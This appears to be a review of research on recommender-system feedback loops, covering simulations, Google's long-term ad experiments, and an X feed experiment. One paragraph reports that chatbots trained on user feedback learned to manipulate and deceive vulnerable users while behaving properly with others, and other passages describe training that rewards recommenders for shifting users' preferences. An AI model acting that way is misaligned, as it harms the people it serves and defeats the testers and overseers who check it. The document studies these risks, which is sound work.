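If predictions have already distorted a site's ratings, the obvious hope is to work backwards to what people would have said without them. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this from a single table of ratings, with no record of what each user had seen. They treat the recorded table as a sum:

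$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{recom}}$$

This has no unique solution without further assumptions, since any rating could come entirely from the user or entirely from the system. So they assume that the recommender works from similarities between items and that users accept its suggestions with a constant probability, $\alpha$. They also assume that the system leaves each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings roughly unchanged, and that its influence shrinks with each pass through the loop.

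The method then splits the table into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like science fiction and dislike romance. Under these assumptions, the loop keeps the patterns but changes their strengths. A pattern with true strength $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ shows up in the recorded ratings with strength

$$\sigma_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1 - \alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}$$

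With $\alpha = 1$, a strength of 0.1 hardly changes, 0.5 becomes 0.67, and 0.9 becomes 4.7. The loop exaggerates the strongest patterns most, and the method applies the formula in reverse to shrink them back.

To estimate a recommender's influence, Sinha and colleagues compared the recovered ratings with the recorded ones and counted the share that departed from a straight-line relationship:

| Dataset | Share of ratings apparently affected |
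|---|---|
| Jester, jokes (two datasets) | 4% and 5% |
| MusicLab, songs without download counts | 11% |
| MusicLab, songs with download counts | 15% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, from smallest to largest dataset | 28%, 30% and 38% |

MusicLab is the most useful test because only one of its two groups could see how often others had downloaded each song. That group's score was higher, as it should be, but the other group's was still 11%, so the method seems to detect influence where there is none. The low Jester scores are less reassuring than they seem, because the researchers describe Jester as having no recommender, yet its data come from an online joke recommender.

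The film results have other possible explanations too. Sinha and colleagues attribute the rising MovieLens scores to influence building up over time, but the larger datasets also contain more users and films. They take Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommendations matched people's tastes better, but it could equally mean that people paid less attention to the recommendations.

The main difficulty is that the formula shrinks strong patterns even when they come from tastes people really share. The method identified recommended items well in simulated data, but the simulated recommender also worked from similarities between items. For real ratings, nobody has the true table to compare the results with.

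The method is also poorly suited to anchoring because it assumes that users' average ratings stay the same. If a site showed everyone predictions half a point too high, all those averages would rise. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls correction after the fact "very problematic", probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items. It recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings, which a site could do by hiding the prediction until the user has rated the film. If the site hid the prediction for only a random share of ratings, it could also measure how much seeing the prediction changes ratings.

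## Simulated recommenders retrained on their own effects

When a prediction shifts one person's rating of a film, the effect can spread, because a recommender uses each person's ratings and clicks to decide what to show everyone else. Outsiders can rarely follow a platform through years of retraining, so researchers mostly simulate the process. They write a rule for how simulated users choose, then repeatedly retrain a recommender on those choices. The results depend heavily on that rule.

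### Users whose tastes never change

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Any change in behaviour therefore had to come from what the recommender showed them. Each user would get a certain satisfaction from each item, between 0 and 1, and could foresee about 98% of it. At each step, user $u$ picked the item $i$ with the highest value of

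$$n^{-0.8} \times P_{ui}$$

where $P_{ui}$ is the satisfaction the user expects and $n$ is the item's position in the recommended list. The first factor reflects people's habit of clicking near the top. It is a strong one, since the item in tenth place has to look 6.3 times as good as the item in first place before the user picks it.

The simulation added ten new items at every step and mixed them into each user's list at random, and no user picked the same item twice. Four of the six recommenders were ordinary ones. One ranked items by overall popularity, one by attributes the user had liked before, one by what the user's friends had picked, and one by matrix factorisation, which describes every user and item with a short list of numbers learned from past choices. The fifth recommended items at random, and the sixth was an "ideal" recommender that had access to every user's true satisfaction.

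Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users picked divided by the number that either picked. If two people each pick five films and have two in common, the index is 2/8, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pair would have had with the ideal recommender, which left the similarity that the users' tastes don't justify.

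The simulations used two training schedules, each 100 steps long. In one, users saw random new items for 50 steps, the recommender trained once, and the simulation ran for another 50. In the other, the recommender first trained after ten steps and then retrained at every step. With a single training, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes warranted, and the excess kept growing.

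Satisfaction didn't rise to match. The users whose satisfaction fell furthest short of the ideal tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. The similarity may not have caused the loss, because a user with unusual tastes is hard to describe with a short list of numbers, and a poor description could produce both.

The two schedules also differ in more than the number of trainings. The recommender that trained once could only recommend items from the first 50 steps, while the retrained one started with much less data and could also recommend items that arrived later. So retraining on its own output probably explains some of the gap between the two schedules, but the simulation doesn't measure how much.

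*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces open software for such simulations, describes an attempt to rebuild the study from its published description. The team ran each recommender 400 times on each schedule and found the same pattern. But the description was ambiguous about some details that affected the results, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance. The team tried many versions and kept the one that came closest to the original. The match makes a coding error in the original less likely, but it is weaker evidence that other reasonable simulators would produce the same pattern.

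Chaney and colleagues also warned that the bias of logged data towards the old recommender can distort published research. MovieLens, for example, recommends by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of similar people. Researchers compare all kinds of recommenders on its public datasets, where collaborative filtering will probably look better than it should. Chaney and colleagues argued this without measuring the size of the error. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data to correct for past recommendations raised satisfaction and reduced the excess similarity. However, Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which methods that reduced bias at first failed after many rounds of retraining.

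### More variety for each shopper, fewer products overall

Users can become more alike without all buying the same few things, so researchers measure the spread of demand separately. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient. For $n$ items with counts $w_1$ to $w_n$ and an average count of $\bar{w}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{w}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all counts are equal and close to 1 when a single item accounts for nearly all of the total. The collective Gini measures how unevenly total sales are spread across all the products in the shop. The individual Gini measures how unevenly one person's purchases are spread across only the products that person has bought.

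These two can move in opposite directions. Suppose four people each make four purchases a month from a shop with eight products:

| Shopper | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 coffee, 1 vitamins | 1 each of coffee, vitamins, batteries, soap |
| Ben | 3 tea, 1 batteries | 1 each of tea, vitamins, batteries, soap |
| Carla | 3 dog food, 1 soap | 1 each of dog food, vitamins, batteries, soap |
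| Dev | 3 paint, 1 candles | 1 each of paint, vitamins, batteries, soap |

Every shopper now buys four products instead of two, and the individual Gini falls from 0.25 to 0. But vitamins, batteries and soap now make up 12 of the 16 purchases, up from 3, and nobody buys candles, so the collective Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The recommender made each basket more varied by adding the same three products to all of them.

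*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. For each purchase, a simulated shopper picked from the recommender's top 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose without the recommender. The recommender retrained every month for two years. The table shows how the outcome changed between adoption rates of 0% and 100% for the two models that differed most. LightGCN learns from the network of who bought what, and NeuMF is a neural version of matrix factorisation.

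| Change from no adoption to full adoption | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini | −11% | −35% |
| Collective Gini | +28% | About the same |
| Average Jaccard similarity between shoppers | +110% | −33% |

At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular product categories. Each shopper spread their purchases fairly evenly over those 20, while everything else in the shop stopped selling. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven models, avoided this. Neither model made much difference to how varied the lightest buyers' purchases were.

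In a second simulation, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on Amazon purchases and on listening histories from the music site Last.fm. On Amazon, full adoption of the SpectralCF model raised the collective Gini from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, every model made individual listening much more even, while the collective Gini changed little. The researchers link the milder effects to how sparse the music data are, with 366 listeners and 9,254 artists.

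Before the simulation, they tested each model's accuracy and its item coverage, the share of the catalogue it recommends. On Amazon, coverage was very low for SpectralCF (1.7%), DCN-V2 (4.1%) and BPR (7.5%), and ranged from 39% to 71% for the other five models. The same three models later concentrated demand most sharply and made shoppers most alike. Accuracy alone would not have identified all three, since BPR ranked third of the eight. With only eight models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a test before deployment can catch some of the risk if it measures more than accuracy.

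The 2026 simulation also tracked the measures month by month. At any fixed adoption rate, the individual Gini rose over time, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually removes the extra variety for each person.

That conclusion looks too strong. They report the rise at every adoption rate, and their rates start at zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. If the rise happens there too, the recommender can't be its only cause. The measure may be responsible, because the individual Gini tends to rise as a purchase history gets longer. Someone who buys coffee and one new product every week has a Gini of 0.17 after two weeks and 0.41 after ten, even though their habits haven't changed.

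A lower individual Gini doesn't always mean more variety. A person who buys only tea and coffee, in equal amounts, has a Gini of 0, the lowest possible. The study makes a similar point about SpectralCF on Last.fm, where users mostly spread their listening more evenly across artists they already played.

The two simulations give somewhat different results for Amazon, although they use the same source of data and the same rule for how shoppers choose. In the 2025 simulation, following recommendations clearly reduced the individual Gini for every model. In the 2026 simulation, the change was mild, and for some models the Gini rose slightly at intermediate adoption rates. SpectralCF had a moderate effect on similarity in the 2025 simulation and one of the largest in the 2026 one. The 2026 simulation used fewer customers and trained the models on more than the last four months of purchases. If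 choices like these can change the results this much, the percentages are rough estimates at best.

### Interests that grow with exposure

In the simulations so far, the recommender changes what people choose but not what they like. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the liking change as well. A user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, positive for liking and negative for dislike. When the recommender shows the item, the user clicks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, and then the interest moves:

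$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{after a click} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{after no click} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user has an interest of 0.5 in thrillers, which means a 62% chance of a click, and let $\delta$ be 0.01. The interest then goes up 62% of the time and down 38%, so it rises by about 0.0024 per showing on average. As it rises, clicks become more likely and the rise speeds up. The table gives the chance of a click after different numbers of showings, ignoring random variation.

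| Number of showings | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.5, $\delta = 0.01$ | 62% | 69% | 78% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Starts at −0.5, $\delta = 0.01$ | 38% | 31% | 22% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Starts at 0.5, $\delta = -0.01$ | 62% | 58% | 55% | 51% | 50% |

In the last row, a click reduces the user's interest, as it might if they get bored. Their interest settles near neutral no matter how often they see the item.

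Luck decides the outcome for users near neutral, much as it does in an urn with few balls. A user who starts at 0.05 has a 51% chance of clicking, but about 30% of such users end up never clicking.

Jiang and colleagues proved that a user's interest in an item goes to plus or minus infinity with certainty if the recommender keeps showing the item forever and three general conditions hold. In practice, the user ends up always clicking on the item or never clicking on it. First, each change in interest must be limited in size. Second, interest must always have some chance of moving outwards. Third, the average change must be upwards by at least a fixed amount above some high level of interest, and downwards by at least that amount below some low level.

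The condition holds when $\delta$ is positive and fails when it is negative, because the average change then moves interest back towards neutral. The paper says that interest in every item in its simulation must run away, but the simulation drew each item's $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so the theorem covers only about half of them. A weaker theorem in the paper covers the rest, showing that interest will eventually exceed any limit as long as it has some chance of moving outwards. But with a $\delta$ of −0.01, interest stays within about 0.2 of neutral 95% of the time and would take longer than a human lifetime to reach 1.

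In this model, the recommender controls only how often the user sees an item. If it keeps showing the item, that frequency affects how soon the user's interest runs away, but not whether it does. In the simulation, the recommender showed five of 100 items at each step. A random recommender shows a given item once every 20 steps on average, so 500 showings take about 10,000 steps, while a recommender that always includes the item needs only 500. Recommenders that learned from clicks soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure.

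Exploration slowed the drift, but not always. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to a recommender that had access to the user's exact interests. A little noise sped up the drift, because it led the recommender to show items with a larger $\delta$ than its top-ranked ones. Adding more noise beyond that point slowed the drift.

Adding new items helped more reliably. If a recommender shows five items per step and never shows any item more than 100 times, it needs one new item every 20 steps. With that limit, the click probability of the user in the first row of the table would level off at 69%. In the simulation, which ran for 10,000 steps, a recommender that always showed unseen items first nearly stopped the drift when the pool grew from 100 to 600 items. Thompson sampling, which explores less, needed the pool to grow to about 50,000 items. Two other recommenders, one given the user's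 exact interests and the other the exact $\delta$ of every item, never stopped the drift because neither needed to try new items.

This remedy works only if users' interest is in single items. The paper allows an "item" to be a whole category, and a site that adds a new thriller every day is still showing thrillers. The model also treats each item and user separately, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this contradicts the principle of collaborative filtering, which learns about one person from others.

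Strictly speaking, the recommender that is given the user's interests isn't in a runaway loop, because its estimates stay correct as the user's taste changes. An accuracy check would not reveal a problem, and accuracy even improves. In the first row of the table, always predicting a click is right 62% of the time at the start and 98% of the time after 500 showings.

### When training rewards changing the users

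A recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training would push a system towards changing its users. This happens only if the change would improve the score and the training process responds to that improvement. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current example, so a benefit that arrives next week has no influence on the adjustment.

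Other training methods do reward a model for the later benefits of its actions. In population-based training, a developer trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If one copy happened to make its users more predictable earlier in training, it now scores well and gets copied. The selection therefore favours copies that change their users, even though no single copy learned to do so.

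Krueger and colleagues built small games to test whether delayed rewards can influence training even when the training goal leaves them out. In one, a learner cooperates or defects at every move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point on the next move. The training goal counts only the current move, so the learner should always defect. Ordinary learners almost always did, but with population-based training and many copies, the learners often cooperated, which means the delayed reward had influenced the training.

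Q-learning, a common method, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, so selection wasn't the only cause. Q-learning keeps an average reward for each action. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it credits cooperation with a point that the previous move earned.

The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which switches each learner to a different copy of the game after every move, so another learner collects the delayed reward. In the games, it reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings.

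"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" also simulates a news site. In this simulation, showing an article at the top always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top articles visited less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The extra change appeared only with models that were more than 60% accurate, and context swapping didn't prevent it.

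Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifting interests into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how easily real readers' interests change. Their finding is that the training method can affect how a recommender treats its users, even when the data and the measure of success stay the same. A company could therefore validate a recommender, change only the method that tunes it, and end up with a system that behaves differently towards users.

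Many platforms now use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over weeks or months, so they deliberately train their recommenders on delayed rewards. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) offers a precise test for whether such a system exploits its influence on users' preferences. A researcher trains the system once as normal and once in a world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If the two versions ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence. The test requires a simulator, because nobody can switch off a recommender's influence on real people.

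In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for platforms to forecast how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before deploying it. They trained a forecasting model on users' past choices, compared its forecast with how preferences would move under random recommendations, and penalised the recommender for straying too far from that baseline. On their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one trained only for the next click, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. Removing the long-term incentive therefore reduced the shift but left much of it in place.

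The forecasts were almost as good as forecasts made with the true rule for how preferences change. But the users were simulated, and the method assumes that the platform knows how people choose given their preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

The right goal for a recommender is also not obvious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. Each either allows some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For instance, a recommender that serves only the preferences users had when they joined will ignore a real new interest in politics.

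Chatbots that learn from users' ratings raise the same problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who gave positive feedback in response. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, a test on 50 random users would include no vulnerable users 36% of the time.

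### Checking the simulated users against real ones

The assumptions about users are the weakest part of all these simulations, and researchers have checked few of them:

| Assumption | Where it matters | Evidence from real people |
|---|---|---|
| People favour items near the top of a list | Chaney and colleagues | Good: the formula approximates measured click rates |
| Seeing or clicking something raises interest in it | Jiang and colleagues; Krueger and colleagues | Indirect and mixed |
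| People accept recommendations at a fixed rate | Both simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues | None offered, though dates and basket sizes come from real histories |

The second assumption has the largest consequences, because reversing the sign of $\delta$ makes a user's interest fade instead of running away. Krueger and colleagues justify it with the finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate after seeing it before. Rating a story as more accurate is quite different from liking thrillers more after seeing thrillers. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens in which the range of films people watched narrowed over time, but also a Facebook study in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. The laboratory experiments with plain ranked lists also found no clear shift in ratings. Some real users probably become more interested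 while others get bored, so a simulation that gives everyone the same rule will exaggerate one effect or the other.

The third assumption is crude because when a shopper in Barlacchi and colleagues' model follows a recommendation, the choice among the 20 products depends on the recommender's scores and not on the shopper's own taste. At full adoption, taste plays no direct part. When the shopper chooses alone, the formula favors popular products, with a small bonus for rare ones. Here taste matters mainly because 40% of the options are products the shopper has often bought before. The model also leaves out prices and brand loyalty. So demand tends to concentrate even before the recommender has any effect.

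Replacing a simulation's recommender with a random one can show what drives the results. *T-RECS* did this in a simulation where content creators make more of whatever users have just clicked on. The creators' output narrowed with every recommender, including the random one. It narrowed more with popularity rankings and social filtering, so the algorithm mattered, but much of the effect came from the rule that creators copy their own successes. *T-RECS* also found that 14 earlier simulation studies had used 14 different sets of measures, which makes it hard to tell whether their findings conflict or only reflect different measures.

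Of the simulation results, the one with the best outside support is that recommenders make each person's choices more varied but users' combined choices more concentrated. Barlacchi and colleagues note that this matches a controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a real retail site, where collaborative filtering made individual purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides direct evidence that real behaviour can also retrain a recommender in ways its operator didn't intend. It studied a campaign on a short-video platform that promoted certain content to users. The promotion revealed a high demand for that content which ordinary use had not brought out. The algorithm learned from the new data and changed its recommendations after the campaign ended, which strengthened the habits of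 heavy use that the campaign was meant to reduce. The paper attributes the algorithm's update to demand that already existed, so users' tastes did not have to change.

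## Long-run experiments on live platforms

Simulated users change in whatever way their programmers decide, so only real users can show how much a recommender changes people over months. A platform can measure this by giving two random groups different versions of a system for a long time and then giving both groups the same version. Any difference that remains comes from their histories. Comparing the same users before and after isn't enough, because seasons, news events and software updates also change what people click on.

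### Identical ads after different histories

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used this idea on its search ads. The team wanted to know whether people who keep seeing useless ads stop clicking on ads in general, an effect it called ads blindness. In the opposite effect, ads sightedness, good ads make people more willing to click.

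An ordinary A/B test gives one random group the current system (A) and another a changed system (B). If B shows more ads, clicks go up immediately because there is more to click on. Any ad blindness develops later and usually has a much smaller effect. The immediate effect also varies with the season and other system updates, and this variation can easily hide the slower effect. The team tried to remove this variation with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

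The experiment worked better when, after months of testing A against B, the team put both groups on A. Since everyone got the same treatment during this "post-period", any difference in clicking had to come from what the B group had experienced earlier. But the team got no results until the test was over.

To follow the change as it happened, the team added a third group. Each day, the software picked a new random set of users from a large pool that normally got A and gave them B for that day only. The long-term B group got B on the same day, so both groups used the same system, but one had months of experience with it and the other had almost none.

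Write $Y(\text{today}, \text{past})$ for the number of clicks, given the system a group has today and the one it had before. The long-run effect of switching to B then has two parts:

$$Y(B,B) - Y(A,A) = \underbrace{Y(B,A) - Y(A,A)}_{\text{immediate}} + \underbrace{Y(B,B) - Y(B,A)}_{\text{learned}}$$

Suppose that users click on 100 ads per 1,000 searches under A. Newcomers to B click on 110, and people who have used B for three months click on 104. The ordinary test would show a gain of four clicks. Comparing the two B groups shows that experience with B has reduced clicks by six, or 5.5%. If Christmas shopping raises everyone's click rate by a fifth, the two B groups click on 132 and 124.8 ads, and the gap is still 5.5%.

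The Los Angeles police trial compared days, which cancelled the accumulated effect of past patrols, whereas Google's comparison cancels the immediate effect and keeps the accumulated one.

Google identified users by their cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone who deletes their cookies or searches on a second device looks like a new user, so the experiments probably underestimated how much users learned. People whose cookies last three months may also be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues replied that ad quality reliably predicted whether users would click more or less, and that a quirk of long-lived cookies wouldn't produce this pattern.

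### Learning curves and fewer ads on phones

The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and then flattened out, roughly along an exponential curve. If $L_\infty$ is the final effect and $h$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, the effect after time $t$ is

$$L(t) = L_\infty\left(1 - 2^{-t/h}\right)$$

So this feedback loop levelled off, but a short test can still underestimate an effect that follows a curve like this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to have half of its final effect on the number of daily users. With $h$ at 30 days, a one-week test would pick up 15% of the final effect, a two-week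 test 28% and a three-month test 88%. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

Some learning is even slower. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. If they follow the same curve, they take more than two months to reach half their final size.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that ad blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on. Quality meant how relevant the ad was and how good its landing page was. In 2011, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, and in what order, to give more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking.

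Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, because the learned effects there were strong. A short test could have supported the opposite decision, since more ads bring in more clicks at first. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked for Google's search ads group, reported that the cut was good for both users and the business. They didn't publish the size of the gain, but Google had little reason to remove half of these ads if it didn't believe the result.

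Google then built a model that predicts a change's long-run effect from short-run measurements. Each data point was a whole study, usually with about three months of treatment, so the team had very few. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system but not for changes to the page design, whose effects were much harder to predict. Building such a model requires first running long experiments on similar changes.

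### How far the Google result applies to recommenders

Choosing ads is similar enough to recommending videos to make a fair comparison. In both cases, software picks a few items from a huge pool and ranks them, partly by how people are likely to respond. Users' experience with earlier items affects how they respond to later ones. Hohnhold and colleagues expected much of their method to work outside advertising, and Sigerson and colleagues treat the long-run effects of ranking changes as the same problem in recommenders and search engines.

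Google's users may have learned something different from the simulated users, though. They learned how far to trust one part of the page, but the study didn't test whether they developed new interests, as the simulated users did when a click on a thriller made them like thrillers more. The study shows that a platform can measure accumulated influence, but it isn't evidence of runaway feedback in users' tastes.

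The comparison also misses any influence that reaches both groups equally. If a platform retrains one model on everybody's clicks, a change in one group's behaviour alters the recommendations for both, and this shared effect cancels out. Keeping each group's training data separate would avoid that, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that separation can make the test differ from the system the company eventually launches.

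Most of their experts thought that a short test rarely gets the direction of an effect wrong. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. A 5% chance of a different decision is small for a single test, but large platforms run at least 10,000 a year. If Netflix's rate held for all of them, about 500 decisions a year would differ. Two months is also fairly short, and companies tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so the long tests that exist are not a representative sample.

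The known reversals often involve quality, as in Google's ads. Facebook removed several quality signals, including ones against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active on most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube instead lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

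### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

On a personalised site, two groups with different histories also have different stored profiles, so comparing them under the same rules measures changes in the users and the profiles together. The campaign that Luo and colleagues studied on a Chinese short-video platform is an example.

The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week from 29 April 2022, its software raised the score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip appeared in their feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from the boosted group and 100,000 from the rest.

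During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the boosted group and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Both groups then had the same ranking rules, as in Google's post-period, so the difference came from what happened during the campaign.

The effect is surprisingly large. In the boosted group, 18.5% of users received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the clips caused the whole increase, the extra 16% of users who received one must have raised their use by about 13% of an average user's total. On a platform where a typical user spends 1.8 hours a day, that is about 14 minutes a day from one extra clip of under thirty seconds. This is more plausible if the clip changed what the system recommended afterwards, as Luo and colleagues argue, than if the clip alone caused the increase. One campaign on one platform is weak evidence for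 an effect this large.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the platform's help. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts.

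The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov. At the start, 76% had the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 580 had switched to the algorithmic feed and 1,841 had switched to the chronological one. The others kept their original feed and served as the comparison groups. About 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

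The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets. Positive numbers on the political measures mean more conservative views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.014) | −0.06 (0.08) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 (0.016) | +0.04 (0.15) |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.026) | 0.00 (0.99) |
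| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.007) | +0.01 (0.77) |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.004) | +0.02 (0.45) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 (0.82) | 0.00 (0.88) |
| Conservative activists' share of followed accounts | +0.18 (0.010) | −0.01 (0.79) |

Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed modestly shifted people's opinions on current issues, but didn't detectably change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. The largest shift in the raw figures was in views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 41% viewed him negatively, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

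The published figures suggest that switching off did not simply reverse the effect of switching on. A full reversal would have lowered the combined measure of political views by 0.12. The figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the change, which excludes a fall anywhere near that size. A test of whether the two effects are equal and opposite gives a p-value of about 0.004.

### Accounts that people kept following

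To find out what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

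People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Other participants, who switched it off, kept following about the same mix of accounts. Those accounts kept appearing in their chronological feeds, which draw on whoever the user follows.

The extension recorded both feeds whichever one a person was using, which allowed the same kind of comparison as Google's post-period. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared that feed after seven weeks between those who had been switched to the algorithm and those who had not. The same rule built the feed in both groups, so any difference came from their histories. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the group that had used the algorithm, an increase of 60%.

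That figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, or from about a sixth more conservative posts to twice as many. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the whole sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

Switching off an algorithm stops it from adding new follows but does not remove the old ones. If an algorithm leads someone to follow two more accounts a week for seven weeks, and they later drop 1% of these accounts each week, they will still follow about eight of the fourteen a year after switching it off. These follows, along with their likes and shares of posts from those accounts during that year, go into the records that a platform could use to train its next model. To restore the earlier data, the platform would have to know which follows and likes the algorithm had caused, and by then people may want to keep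 them.

Researchers who test an algorithm by switching it off can miss effects it has already had. A study during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may have had their effect before the study began. That is reasonable, but the X experiment can't confirm it for other platforms.

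The asymmetry on X could also reflect differences between the two groups of users. People on the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they were older, better educated and more frequent users. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the surveys didn't measure, such as how they react to unfamiliar posts. Switching the algorithm on and later off for the same people would separate the two explanations, but the X experiment changed each person's feed only once.

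### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Experiments on YouTube have mostly found weaker effects on opinion. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people.

In the first three, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted system offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other. The recommendations came from YouTube's real network of related videos, which the researchers had adjusted to create the slant.

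The slanted system raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12. These shifts don't show that anyone's taste had changed, because even someone clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points. Their first choice would match the side of the starting video 75% of the time, the second 62.5%, the third 56% and the fourth 53%, for an average of 62% instead of 50%.

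Nearly all the slanted system's effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The starting video also shifted moderates' opinions in some conditions, so the surveys could detect persuasion.

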